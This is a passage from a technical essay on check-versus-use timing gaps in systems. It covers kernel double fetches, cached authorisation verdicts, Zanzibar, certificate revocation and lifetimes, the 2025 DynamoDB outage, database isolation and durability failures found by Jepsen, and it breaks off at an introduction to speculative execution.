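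Double fetches are the flaw most clearly caused by optimisation. Xu and colleagues note that a kernel could in theory always copy the largest possible message in one go, but developers rarely do this because it is wasteful. The cause of a flaw affects who can repair it. A kernel developer can often correct a double fetch within one function, whereas an application programmer can't add a system call that the operating system lacks.

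### Making the check and the use refer to the same thing

One remedy is to check a file through its handle instead of its name. The program opens the file first, then uses the same handle for the checks and for everything it does afterwards. This ensures that the program uses the file it checked, but anyone with write permission can still change the file's contents. The handle may also lack information needed for the check. On Unix, a user's right to read a file depends partly on the directories along its path, and the handle's permission data doesn't cover those.

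For data in memory, the equivalent is to copy once and then check and use only the copy. Xu and colleagues found four ways to repair a double fetch along these lines:

- replace the two reads with one;
- start the second read after the bytes already copied;
- overwrite the second version of a value with the first;
- refuse the request if the two versions differ.

Replacing two reads with one usually makes the code faster as well as safer, though it can take more lines.

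A kernel can also apply the remedy automatically. *SafeFetch*, by Duta, Aloserij and Giuffrida, describes a version of Linux that saves whatever it reads from a program's memory during a system call. If the kernel reads the same bytes again, it gets the saved copy. The system deletes the copies when the call ends, so later calls can't reuse stale data. On LMBench, a set of speed tests for operating systems, the average slowdown was 4.4%, compared with about 36% for Midas, an earlier defence that intercepted writes to whole blocks of memory.

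*SafeFetch* adds little overhead because most system calls read very little. In a sample of about 317 million calls, 64% read nothing from the program's memory and another 29% read a single piece. *SafeFetch* can't fix the file race, though, because the file a name refers to can still change after the kernel saves the name. Payer and Gross address this in *Protecting Applications Against TOCTTOU Races by User-Space Caching of File Metadata* by caching information about the file behind each name.

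The most thorough remedy is to combine the check and the use into a single atomic operation that nothing else can interrupt. Dean and Hu suggested an option for the `open` call that would apply the user's rights instead of the administrator's. Borisov and colleagues expected this to be as safe as starting a second process and about as fast as an ordinary `open`, and therefore both safer and faster than repeated checks.

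Watson recommended applying the same principle to wrappers by moving the check into the kernel and running it while the kernel holds a lock on the object, so that nothing can change the object before the kernel uses it. Linux and FreeBSD both had frameworks for adding security checks inside the kernel. Anything else that needs the object has to wait for the lock, so this works best when the check is quick. NetBSD and Mac OS X had a framework that could pass the check to an ordinary program, but the kernel could not hold some of its locks while it waited for the result.

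## When a remembered verdict outlives the facts

A system that caches verdicts can act on outdated facts for as long as it keeps an entry, which is usually far longer than the gap between a fresh check and the action that follows it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to be sceptical of remembered authority checks because these save time but may be out of date.

Suppose a service keeps each verdict for five minutes, and an administrator revokes the access of a client that sends it 100 requests a second. If the service stored its last "allow" just before the revocation, it will rely on that verdict for another 300 seconds and wrongly allow 300 × 100 = 30,000 requests. If the verdict was already four minutes old, the service will rely on it for one more minute and wrongly allow 6,000. The average over all possible ages is 15,000.

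Suppose also that a full check takes 100 milliseconds and a lookup in the cache takes 1. Changing the lifetime then has these results:

| Cache lifetime | Requests wrongly allowed, at most | On average | Requests that need a full check | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 | 50 | 1 in 100 | 2 ms |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 ms |
| 1 minute | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1.02 ms |
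| 5 minutes | 30,000 | 15,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1.003 ms |
| 1 hour | 360,000 | 180,000 | 1 in 360,000 | 1.0003 ms |

For a busy client, caching a verdict for one second gives almost all the speed gain. Extending the lifetime to five minutes saves one more millisecond per request but multiplies the longest time an outdated verdict can stay in use by 300. A client that sends one request a minute gains nothing from a one-second cache, which is one reason designers choose longer lifetimes.

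Two design details can make the exposure window longer than the stated lifetime. Some caches restart an entry's timer each time they use it, so at 100 requests a second the entry would never expire. A cache can also get its verdicts from another cache. If the first passes on a verdict that is nearly five minutes old and the second keeps it for five more, the verdict can last almost ten minutes.

The number of requests is a poor measure of harm if a single request can copy a whole customer list. In that case even the one-second cache is too slow, and the designer needs a different method.

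### Zanzibar and the order of changes

In a worldwide service, even a full check may read outdated permissions, because the nearest copy lags behind the original. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handles this in the system that stores permissions for Drive, Photos, YouTube, Calendar and hundreds of other applications. The system held more than two trillion permission entries, with full copies in more than 30 places, and answered over ten million queries a second. Speed matters because one search of a user's documents may need tens or hundreds of checks. The system answered 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds and stayed above 99.999% availability for three years.

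Checking permissions against an out-of-date copy can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, then asks Charlie to add new material to the document. If the next check uses the list from before the removal, Bob sees the new material. The problem can also arise when two permission changes are applied out of order. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves documents into it, which take on the folder's permissions. A server that has applied Charlie's change but not Alice's will show Bob the documents.

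Zanzibar could avoid both errors by always reading the latest permissions, but each check might then have to wait for a distant data centre, and would fail if the data centre was unreachable. It uses a consistency token called a zookie instead:

1. When Charlie saves his changes, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar runs this check on the latest permissions.
2. If the verdict is "allow", Zanzibar returns a zookie with it. The zookie contains a timestamp later than that of every permission change so far, including Bob's removal.
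3. The application stores the zookie and the new version of the document in one atomic write.
4. When Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the zookie with its request for a check.
5. Zanzibar may answer from any copy of the permissions that is at least as recent as the zookie. Every such copy includes Bob's removal, so Bob gets a refusal.

The method needs timestamps that reflect cause and effect worldwide, which Google's Spanner database supplies. These timestamps also solve the folder problem, because Zanzibar evaluates each check against the permissions as they stood at a single moment, and any moment late enough to include Charlie's move also includes Alice's earlier removal.

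A zookie guarantees that the permissions are at least as recent as the document, but not that they are current. If nobody has edited a document since March, its zookie dates from March. A check made just after Alice removes Bob may then use a permissions list from just before the removal, and Bob can read the March version for a little longer. Google's applications often accept this, which is reasonable because Bob could have read the same text earlier in the day. An application that can't accept it can send a zookie from the removal itself. If an application sends no zookie, Zanzibar picks a reasonably recent copy of the permissions, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

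Zanzibar also caches verdicts, and it labels each with the timestamp of the permissions used to reach it, so that a verdict for one time isn't reused for another. With exact timestamps, nearly every label would be unique and the cache would be useless. Zanzibar therefore rounds timestamps up, for instance to the next second or the next ten seconds, so that many checks can share a verdict. Rounding up is safe because the permissions used are never older than the zookie requires.

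The need for fresh data slows checks only when an application asks for it. In one week of December 2018, checks with zookies less than ten seconds old were about a hundred times rarer than checks with older ones. Both kinds typically took about 3 milliseconds, but at the 95th percentile the checks with recent zookies took 60 milliseconds and the others about 9, because a check with a recent zookie often has to contact another region.

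### Certificates and the missing reply

A website's certificate records a verdict that browsers rely on for months. A certificate authority confirms that an applicant controls a domain name, then signs a certificate that ties the name to the applicant's cryptographic key. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a proposal before the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules, states that a certificate represents the facts when it is issued and becomes less reliable over time. The domain may change hands, or someone may steal the key. The authority can revoke the certificate early, but notice of the revocation then has to reach every browser.

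For years browsers asked the authority about each certificate through a service called OCSP, and cached the replies. According to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, Firefox kept a reply until it expired, which could take ten days, or until the user restarted the browser. If no valid reply came within two seconds, Firefox accepted the certificate anyway.

A system fails open if it allows an action when a check times out or breaks, and fails closed if it refuses. Browsers had practical reasons to fail open. Hotel and airport networks often block everything except a secure sign-in page until the user has signed in, so a browser that insisted on a reply to its check could not load that page. A fault at one certificate authority would also have cut users off from every site that used its certificates.

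An attacker who wants to exploit a stolen key must also control the victim's connection, so they can usually block the revocation check. In the ImperialViolet blog post *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), the Google engineer Adam Langley compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A check that works 99% of the time may be worthless if the other 1% includes the attacks. Langley put the median time for a successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second, so users were being delayed for very little protection. The certificate authority also learned which sites they visited.

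Unlike browsers, Google's applications deny access unless Zanzibar explicitly permits it. This is practical because Zanzibar almost always replies. Browsers could not count on a reply across hundreds of millions of connections to servers run by other organisations.

Chrome's developers decided to send browsers a list of revoked certificates through the update system. To defeat it, an attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of blocking one check during the attack. But Mozilla's *CRLite* estimates that the list includes only about 35,000 of some four million revocations, or about 1%. Langley had expected most revocations to be administrative and safe to leave out. Mozilla objects that about half have no stated reason and that nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

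CRLite, Mozilla's system, compresses all publicly logged revocations into about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and checks certificates against it without contacting anyone. As the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. This faster design also gives better protection because the check doesn't depend on a reply that could go missing and be ignored, although a revocation can take half a day or more to arrive.

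Certificate authorities are also dropping live checks. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, closed its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason and also cited the resources needed to run the service, which handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak.

### Shorter lifetimes

The industry is now turning to expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum passed a ballot to shorten certificate lifetimes, with no votes against and support from all four browser makers that voted. Under the schedule Helme describes in *shorter certificates are coming*, the maximum lifetime of a new certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Enforcement of these limits is, in the ballot's words, "incredibly reliable", because a browser needs only a clock to apply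 them.

The ballot also shortens the time for which a certificate authority may cache its check that an applicant controls a domain. Until that time runs out, the authority may issue further certificates without checking again. Under the old limits, it could issue a 398-day certificate based on a 398-day-old check, so browsers could rely on a fact that nobody had confirmed for 796 days. The 2029 limits reduce that total to 57 days, 47 for the certificate and 10 for the check. *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) describes Let's Encrypt's plan to reduce its own total from 120 days (90 + 30) to 45 days and 7 hours by February 2028.

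Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, presents them as a way to rely less on revocation, and heise online's *Let's Encrypt* reports that they contain no addresses for looking up revocations. A browser that would have missed a revocation can trust a compromised certificate for less than seven days, instead of up to 90. Firefox users may gain less, because Mozilla's rules exempt certificates that last under ten days from revocation checks. If the owner notices a theft at once, CRLite could block a 90-day certificate before a six-day one would expire.

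Short lifetimes leave little time to fix a failed renewal. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, calculates that a site which replaces its 47-day certificates after 30 days has about two weeks to fix a problem. With seven-day certificates replaced after four days, it has three days, and perhaps only one working day if the fault appears at a weekend. Let's Encrypt has no plans to make its six-day certificates the default. But Apple has announced a seven-day limit, so Ristić expects one for the next generation of certificates, which must withstand quantum computers.

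### The plan that was no longer newer

In October 2025, an out-of-date verdict disrupted much of the internet, although no cache in the usual sense was involved. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a database called DynamoDB, which programs find through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes how the company kept those addresses up to date. A program called the Planner produced plans that assigned traffic to machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied each plan to a long list of endpoints, the names that customers connect to.

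Before an Enactor applied a plan, it checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in place. It then relied on that verdict for the whole list. This normally took little time, but on the night of 19 October the following happened:

1. One Enactor passed the check and began to apply its plan, but met unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
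3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and with it every address for the endpoint.

The deletion also left the system in a state no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct it by hand. New connections to DynamoDB in the region began failing at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 AM and restored the DNS records by 2:25 AM. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as old records expired from their caches. Other services that depend on DynamoDB took much longer to recover, and the event lasted until 2:20 PM, about fourteen and a half hours in total.

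AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the flaw and add safeguards before restarting them. The fault made data unreachable but did not expose it, so it harmed availability, not security. AWS says it uses separate Enactors for resilience. It gives no reason for checking only once and does not present the one-time check as a speed optimisation.

Each Enactor updated an endpoint in a single transaction, so two of them could not leave a mixture of plans behind. But they compared plan ages outside the transaction. If each transaction had repeated the comparison, the first Enactor would have found a newer plan at the endpoint and stopped.

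### Comparing the remedies

Expiry is the simplest remedy, and the only one that works when nobody has noticed that the facts have changed, as with an undiscovered theft of a key. But it also discards verdicts that are still correct, as happened in a second stage of the AWS outage. A management system held a lease on each physical server that hosts customers' virtual machines, and it needed DynamoDB to renew each lease every few minutes. While DynamoDB was down, leases ran out, and servers without one could not accept new virtual machines. When DynamoDB came back, so many leases needed renewing that attempts timed out before finishing. Engineers did not finish restoring the leases until 5:28 AM.

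In active invalidation, the source tells each cache to discard a verdict when the facts change. This can shorten the exposure window to the time a message takes to arrive, but the source must keep track of every cache, and a lost message leaves the old verdict in place. A cache may also request a verdict just before a change and store it just after the invalidation message arrives. Designers therefore usually set an expiry time as well. Waiting for every cache to confirm a message closes some of these gaps but slows down each change. Pang and colleagues note that invalidation limits how many writes Chubby, Google's lock service, can handle. This limit matters less for data that rarely changes, and in Zanzibar reads outnumbered writes by about a hundred to one.

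A system that uses version numbers records which version of the facts a verdict came from and compares it with the current version before using the verdict. This makes the stored verdict what Lampson calls a hint, a guess to confirm before use. Zanzibar protects changes to permissions this way. An application reads an object's permissions along with a special "lock" entry, prepares its changes, and submits them to take effect only if nobody has modified the lock entry since it was read. If somebody has, the application starts again.

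A version check fails if the current version number comes from a stale cache, or if the number doesn't change with everything the verdict depends on. A document's version, for example, may stay the same when Bob leaves a group that has access to it. The comparison and the action must also form one atomic step, or the facts may change between them. The comparison is quick, but fetching the current number may require a request to a distant data centre. Zookies avoid most of those requests because the application stores the minimum acceptable version beside the document.

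The last option is to recheck only high-risk actions. Zanzibar checks edits against the latest permissions but lets most reads use older ones. The makers of coding agents face a similar choice about which remembered approvals to trust. Someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and it is easy to underestimate the risk of reads.

Suppose one in 100 requests from the client sending 100 requests a second is a deletion. The service could run a full check on every deletion and keep its five-minute cache for reads, at an average of about 2 milliseconds per request. After a revocation, this would allow no wrongful deletions but up to 29,700 wrongful reads. At the same average time per request, the service could instead cache everything for one second and allow at most 100 wrongful requests, about one of them a deletion. If the service holds medical records and has good backups, the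 one-second cache is better because the service can restore a deleted record but can't undo a disclosure.

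## Databases: rules tested on old data and writes confirmed too early

In the AWS outage, each Enactor compared the ages of two plans outside the transaction that installed one of them. A transaction groups reads and writes so that either all of its changes take effect or none do. Programmers usually close the gap between a check and an action by putting both in the same transaction. But to save time, many databases let transactions overlap in ways that reopen the gap. A transaction can then test a rule on data that has already changed, which breaks currency. Databases also save time by confirming to a client that a change is safe when they have only begun to store it, which breaks precedence.

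### Isolation levels

If every transaction obeys a rule when it runs alone, the rule also holds after any number of transactions run one after another. But running them that way is slow, because a transaction waiting for a disk holds up the rest. Databases therefore run many at once and try to get the same result.

An execution is serialisable if it is equivalent to running the same transactions one at a time in some order. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines equivalence through conflicts. Two actions conflict if they belong to different transactions, involve the same data and at least one is a write. Two executions of the same transactions are equivalent if they put every conflicting pair in the same order.

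Locks can guarantee this. Each transaction locks whatever it reads or writes, and takes no new locks once it has released one. It must also lock its search conditions, so that a transaction counting the doctors on call, for example, stops others from adding a doctor until it finishes. Locking makes transactions wait for each other, and a long report that only reads data can hold up every transaction that needs to change that data.

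An isolation level is a setting that limits how much concurrent transactions can interfere with one another. Lower levels let designers "trade throughput for correctness", as Berenson and colleagues put it. Under Read Committed, a transaction never reads another's uncommitted changes, but the data it has read may change before it ends. Under snapshot isolation, a transaction reads the database as it stood at a single moment, normally when the transaction began. The database keeps old versions of the data, so reads never wait for writes. A transaction that makes changes can commit only if no other transaction has committed a change to the same items since its snapshot.

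This last rule prevents lost updates, in which one transaction overwrites another's change without having read it. Suppose two orders arrive together, and each reads a gift card's £50 balance and tries to spend all of it. Both write to the same record, so snapshot isolation aborts the second. Read Committed can allow both to commit.

### Two doctors on call

Suppose a hospital requires at least one doctor on call, and tonight there are two, Dr Ahmed and Dr Brown. Each asks the rota program for the night off. The program counts the doctors on call and lets one leave if the count is at least two. Under snapshot isolation, the following can happen:

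1. Ahmed's transaction starts. Its snapshot has two doctors on call.
2. Brown's transaction starts, with the same two doctors in its snapshot.
3. Ahmed's transaction counts two doctors and takes Ahmed off the rota.
4. Brown's transaction counts two doctors and takes Brown off the rota.
5. Ahmed's transaction commits, because nobody else has changed Ahmed's record.
6. Brown's transaction commits, because nobody else has changed Brown's record.

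No doctor is now on call. If the transactions had run one after the other, in either order, the second would have counted one doctor and refused the change, so the execution isn't serialisable. Both checks counted correctly, but Brown's used a snapshot that was out of date by the time the transaction committed. At each commit, the database checked only for conflicts between two writes to the same record.

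Berenson and colleagues named this error write skew. Their example is a bank that lets one of several jointly held accounts go negative as long as the total does not. They also describe a rule that a set of tasks may not exceed eight hours in total. Two transactions each find a total of seven hours and each add a one-hour task, which brings the total to nine.

The simplest remedy is to run the transactions at the serialisable level. The database then makes one of them wait or aborts it, and the program must be able to retry an aborted transaction. A programmer who wants to keep the faster level can lock both doctors' records before counting, so that the second request can't rely on the old count. Locking existing records doesn't help with the eight-hour rule, because each transaction adds a record that didn't exist when the other calculated its total. For that rule, the programmer can make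 every request update one shared record, such as the total for the day, which turns write skew into a conflict that snapshot isolation detects. Both methods depend on someone noticing the rule and protecting it in every transaction that could break it.

| Isolation level | Reads unfinished changes | Lost update | Write skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Uncommitted | Possible | Possible | Possible |
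| Read Committed | Prevented | Possible | Possible |
| Snapshot isolation | Prevented | Prevented | Possible |
| Serialisable | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

### Gift cards that pay twice

These errors occur only when two requests overlap, which rarely happens in a shop with little traffic. An attacker can cause the overlap by sending many requests at once. In March 2014, someone used this method against Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, to move coins between accounts before the exchange updated the balances. The thief took all the bitcoins stored there, and Flexcoin shut down.

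In *ACIDRain*, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) looked for similar flaws in twelve web-shop programs, which together ran about two million sites. They installed each program on their own machine, used the shop as a customer would, and recorded every command the program sent to its database. Their tool then worked out whether requests like the recorded ones, running at the same time, could give a result that would be impossible if they ran one at a time, in any order. The tool can find a flaw even if the requests never overlapped in the recording.

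The tool reported a median of 726 suspicious pairs of operations per program. Many were harmless, so the researchers narrowed the search to data that mattered for three business rules, which reduced the median to 37. They then tried to trigger the errors on their own installations and confirmed 22 flaws:

- In nine cases, the stock count could stop matching the orders.
- In eight cases, a customer could spend a gift voucher more than its limit allowed.
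- In five cases, a customer could receive goods that the payment didn't cover.

Only one program, Spree, had none of these flaws. Warszawski and Bailis did not test live shops, whose owners might have fixed the problems. For eight of the 22 flaws, they added a 200-millisecond delay between the program and its database, so those eight may be harder to exploit in practice.

Weak isolation caused only five of the 22 flaws reported in *ACIDRain*. In the other 17, the programmers had not put the check and the change in the same transaction, so no isolation level could have prevented the flaws. Those 17 are programming errors, so most of the evidence in *ACIDRain* is not about optimisation. Chen, Kwon and Lee report in *RACEDB* that automated tools still often miss such flaws because application logic and database operations interact in complicated ways.

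Warszawski and Bailis found that MySQL, Oracle, PostgreSQL and SAP HANA all behaved as Read Committed by default, which allowed the other five flaws. The strongest isolation level removed all five on MySQL and PostgreSQL. One remained on Oracle and SAP HANA because their strongest level was snapshot isolation. PostgreSQL and Oracle still use Read Committed by default.

### Confirming a write before it is safe

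Durability is the promise that once a database has confirmed a transaction, the transaction's changes will survive a crash. Clients act on the confirmation, for example by sending goods or deleting their own copy of a message. The database can't take a confirmation back, so it needs to secure the data first. Three optimisations let it confirm too early.

An operating system buffers writes by keeping newly written data in memory and copying it to disk later, much as a processor core holds writes in its store buffer. Until the data is copied, it survives a crash of the database program but not a power failure. A program that needs the data to be on disk before it continues calls `fsync`, which makes the operating system copy the data and waits for the copy to finish.

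Databases also delay flushing, which means calling `fsync` on a timer instead of before each confirmation. MariaDB's *--innodb-flush-log-at-trx-commit* describes a setting that controls this for the log, the file in which the database first records each change:

| Setting | At each commit | Copied to disk | If the database program crashes | If the power fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Once a second | Can lose confirmed changes | Can lose confirmed changes |
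| 2 | Log passes to the operating system | Once a second | Keeps them | Can lose confirmed changes |
| 1 | Log goes to disk | At each commit | Keeps them | Keeps them |

If a system confirms 1,000 transactions a second and flushes once a second, up to about 1,000 confirmed transactions are at risk at any moment. If it flushes every two minutes, the number rises to 120,000. (Group commit, in which several transactions share one flush, also saves time but confirms none of them early.)

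Under asynchronous replication, the main server confirms a change before any other server has a copy. If the main server fails before copying the change, the standby that takes over won't have it, even if the main server had written it to disk. *Run Jepsen against CloudNativePG to see sync replication prevent data loss* (2025) demonstrates this loss on PostgreSQL. Synchronous replication prevents it by making the main server wait for a standby before confirming, but each commit then depends on a second machine and the network.

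The losses become more frequent as a system gets busier. A follow-up, *Losing data is harder than I expected* (2025), reports that tripling the transaction rate raised the frequency of loss from 24% to 80% with 50 client threads, and from 8% to 39% with 20. A trial under light load can therefore make a risky setting look safer than it is.

### The flush that succeeded the second time

A database can wait for every flush and still get a false answer. In March 2018 Craig Ringer, a PostgreSQL developer, reported a case of this on the project's mailing list. PostgreSQL flushes its log before confirming a transaction and updates its main data files later. Once those files are safely on disk, it no longer needs the older part of the log and can reuse the space. On Linux, a disk error could lead to the following:

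1. PostgreSQL wrote changed data to a file, and Linux held the data in memory.
2. Linux tried to copy the data to disk and failed.
3. Linux marked the data in memory as saved anyway, so that a broken disk would not fill the memory with data that had nowhere to go.
4. PostgreSQL called `fsync`, and Linux reported the error.
5. PostgreSQL tried again. Linux had no unsaved data left for that file, so the second `fsync` succeeded.
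6. PostgreSQL concluded that the file was safe and discarded the part of the log that held the only good copy of the change.

PostgreSQL's developers had assumed that a successful `fsync` covered everything written since the last successful one. On Linux it covered only data still marked as unsaved, so after one call failed, the next skipped the data that the first had failed to save. Buffering made this possible because the original write had already reported success by the time the disk failed.

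In February 2019 the developers changed PostgreSQL to shut down if `fsync` fails, then restart and rebuild its data from the log. A temporary disk fault can now interrupt service, but the database no longer retries a failed `fsync` and discards the log if the retry succeeds.

### Independent tests

Kyle Kingsbury's Jepsen project tests whether databases behave as their vendors promise. It runs the real software on several machines and sends it random operations, often while cutting network links or crashing machines. In many of the tests, transactions add unique numbers to lists. Reading a list later shows which additions survived and in what order. A program then checks whether any execution that the vendor's promise allows could have produced those results.

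Jepsen says its method can find errors but can't prove that there are none. The checking program can also be wrong. In October 2026 Jepsen fixed a major bug in one of its checks, but this was not the list-based check used for the Amazon and MariaDB results below. Some vendors pay for their reports, but Kingsbury did the Amazon, NATS and MariaDB work unpaid.

**Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL.** Kingsbury (2025), in *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4*, tested clusters that keep copies of a database in several data centres and let clients read from the copies. He used PostgreSQL's "Repeatable Read" setting, which is meant to provide snapshot isolation, and introduced no faults. The clusters still violated snapshot isolation every few minutes, in every version he tested from 13.15 to 17.4.

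Suppose transactions T1 and T2 change different records at about the same time. One client sees T1's change but not T2's, so T1 must have committed before that client's snapshot and T2 after it. Another client sees T2's change but not T1's, so T2 must have committed first. No single order of commits fits both views, which database researchers call a long fork.

AWS's *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas* confirmed the finding and explained the cause. When a transaction commits, the main server records it in the log and then separately removes it from a list of unfinished transactions. Two transactions can be logged in one order and removed from the list in the other. Queries on the main server see transactions in the order they leave the list, but queries on the copies see them in log order, so the two can disagree about which transaction came first.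 This can happen on any PostgreSQL cluster with readable copies, and PostgreSQL's developers had discussed it since at least 2013. AWS said that the problem rarely causes errors in applications and that it was working with the PostgreSQL community on a fix. In the meantime, it advised customers not to rely on the order of independent transactions. Kingsbury suggested sending safety-critical transactions only to the main server, which gives up the speed gained by reading from copies.

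NATS is a messaging system whose JetStream component stores messages on several servers. Its developers promised in their documentation that JetStream had "successfully persisted" every message it acknowledged. Kingsbury (2025), in *NATS 2.12.1*, found that by default JetStream acknowledged messages immediately but flushed them to disk only every two minutes. In one test, simulated power failures made a cluster lose 131,418 of 930,005 messages, about 14%.

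NATS engineers replied that most customers put their servers in separate data centres, which rarely lose power together. But in principle a single power failure is enough. Suppose a cluster has three servers and acknowledges a message once two of them have it:

1. Servers A and B hold the message in memory, and A acknowledges it. The message to C is delayed.
2. B loses power and restarts without the message.
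3. The network cuts off A.
4. B and C form a majority, elect a leader and carry on as if the message had never existed.

With a ten-second flush interval, Kingsbury caused such losses by combining one simulated power failure with paused processes. After he restarted all the servers and restored the network, they still disagreed about which messages existed.

NATS added a description of the risk to its documentation. In a reply from the company Synadia, Twigg (2025, *Jepsen*) defended the flush interval as a choice between speed and durability, and pointed out that operators can set it to "always". According to NATS's own documentation, this setting could reduce throughput to a few hundred messages a second.

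The NATS 2.12 upgrade guide says another asynchronous optimisation has "no downsides with respect to consistency", because the server still persists each message in a replicated log first. Kingsbury's results from the same version suggest that "persists" here can mean that the server has passed the data to the operating system, which may still hold it only in memory.

**MariaDB Galera Cluster.** Galera copies each transaction to several MariaDB servers. MariaDB's guide recommended setting 0 for these clusters, on the grounds that a crashed server can recover its data from another. *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (Kingsbury, 2026) reports that a cluster with this setting regularly lost confirmed transactions in tests that crashed all three of its servers at about the same time.

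The recommendation had a long history. Yurchenko (2013), in *Is innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit=0 safe for wsrep-cluster?*, told a user that the setting was certainly safe as long as more than one server was running, and that sending data to another server was faster than flushing it to a rotating disk. His condition matters because servers don't always fail independently. If each of three servers is down for one hour in a thousand, at unrelated times, all three are down together for one hour in a billion. But a flood or a fault in a shared power supply can take down all three at once, however reliable each one is.

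When Kingsbury described the losses on MariaDB's mailing list in January 2026, Teemu Ollakka suspected the flush setting and saw no failures in a few runs with it set to 1. In Kingsbury's longer tests, that value greatly reduced the losses, but once every few hours a combination of crashes and network failures still made the cluster lose confirmed changes, including about nineteen seconds of writes in one run. MariaDB's bug report for this second problem, *Galera*, was marked critical and was still unresolved in June 2026. The clusters also lost updates when nothing had failed, although MariaDB placed their isolation level between Repeatable Read and Serialisable.

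### Whether anyone chose the weaker guarantee

Vendors can reply that they document these settings and that customers choose them, which is a fair answer for some uses. A system that counts page views can lose a second of data without harm, so waiting for the disk each time would be wasteful. Some operators do make an informed choice. According to a release note on OpenDev for OpenStack, a set of programs for running data centres, setting 2 can greatly speed up writes but may lose the last second of transactions if the database shuts down abruptly.

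The reply doesn't apply to products that break their documented guarantees, because customers could not have accepted a risk that nobody had told them about. The RDS clusters did not provide the snapshot isolation that PostgreSQL normally provides at that level. *VoltDB 6.3* (Kingsbury, 2016) describes an earlier case, in which internal optimisations and bugs caused stale reads and lost updates in a database advertised as strictly serialisable. VoltDB paid for that report and fixed the problems in version 6.4.

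Even a documented risk can be hard to find. Kingsbury found only two mentions of NATS's delayed flush, one in release notes and the other in the description of a configuration option. MariaDB's page on the flush setting warns that 0 gives no guarantees in a crash, but its guide to clusters called the same value "a safer, recommended option". Kingsbury found only one mention of Galera's isolation level, on a page of tips for converting to Galera, under the heading "Transaction size".

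The name of an isolation level is also not a reliable guide to what it guarantees. "Repeatable Read" means snapshot isolation in PostgreSQL, but Warszawski and Bailis found that MySQL's level of that name behaved as Read Committed. Jepsen notes in its report on PostgreSQL 12.3 that PostgreSQL's "serializable" level was actually snapshot isolation before version 9.1, so a programmer who chose it to protect the on-call rule could still have ended up with no doctors on call.

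The evidence on what developers know about their defaults is mostly indirect. Eleven of the twelve shop programs had at least one flaw, and Warszawski and Bailis found no documentation that told shop owners to change the isolation level. That suggests many developers had not considered the isolation level, though some may have decided that overlapping orders were too rare to matter. GitLab's *NATS*, a ticket in which a team decided to review its settings, says the two-minute default "may or may not be the right setting". Even Kingsbury, who tests databases for a living, first used setting 0 because MariaDB's guide recommended it.

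These cases make it unlikely that most people who run the weaker settings chose them knowingly, so the default matters more than the documentation. When the default is safe, an operator who needs more speed has to look for the faster setting and is likely to read the warning on the way. An operator who never looks at the settings may learn the risk of a fast default only after losing data.

Safe defaults are practical for many products. MongoDB, etcd and TiDB, among others, flush data to disk before confirming a write. So does TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions. Jepsen's *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* found only two safety problems in tests paid for by TigerBeetle's maker, and from version 0.16.30 the database appeared to provide the strong form of serialisability its maker promised. Kingsbury recommended that NATS either make the safer "always" setting the default or document the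 risk prominently, and NATS did the latter. Version 2.15, dated 17 September 2026 in NATS's *Find release information*, improves the performance of "always" for replicated streams, according to NATS's announcement.

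## Processors that compute before the check is settled

Processors carry out some steps before the checks those steps depend on are settled. Unlike a database, which can't take back a write confirmation it sent too early, a processor is designed to cancel a step that turns out to be wrong and return to its earlier state. Until 2018, designers generally assumed that a cancelled step had no consequences for security.

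### Guessing ahead

Programs are full of branches, points where the next instruction depends on a condition. If the condition depends on a value in main memory, the processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for that value to arrive.

To avoid idling, the processor uses a branch predictor, a circuit that records how recent branches turned out and predicts the next one. The processor saves a checkpoint of its registers, which hold the values it is working on, and continues along the predicted path. This technique is called speculative execution. When the missing value arrives, the processor compares the real outcome with the prediction. If they match, it commits the results and has saved the waiting time. If they differ, it restores the checkpoint and takes the other path, losing about as much time as it would have by waiting.

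If a loop tests 1,000 times whether it has reached the end of a list, and each test depends on a value that takes 200 cycles to arrive, a processor that waits every time would idle for 200,000 cycles. If it instead always predicts that the loop will continue, it is wrong only at the last test and can do useful work while it waits for the other 999 values.

The predictor also handles branches with many possible destinations. In an indirect branch, the program calculates where to go next, for example when it picks one of several functions to run. A return takes the program back to the place that called the current function. For both, the processor stores likely destinations and starts running code at one of them before it knows the real one.

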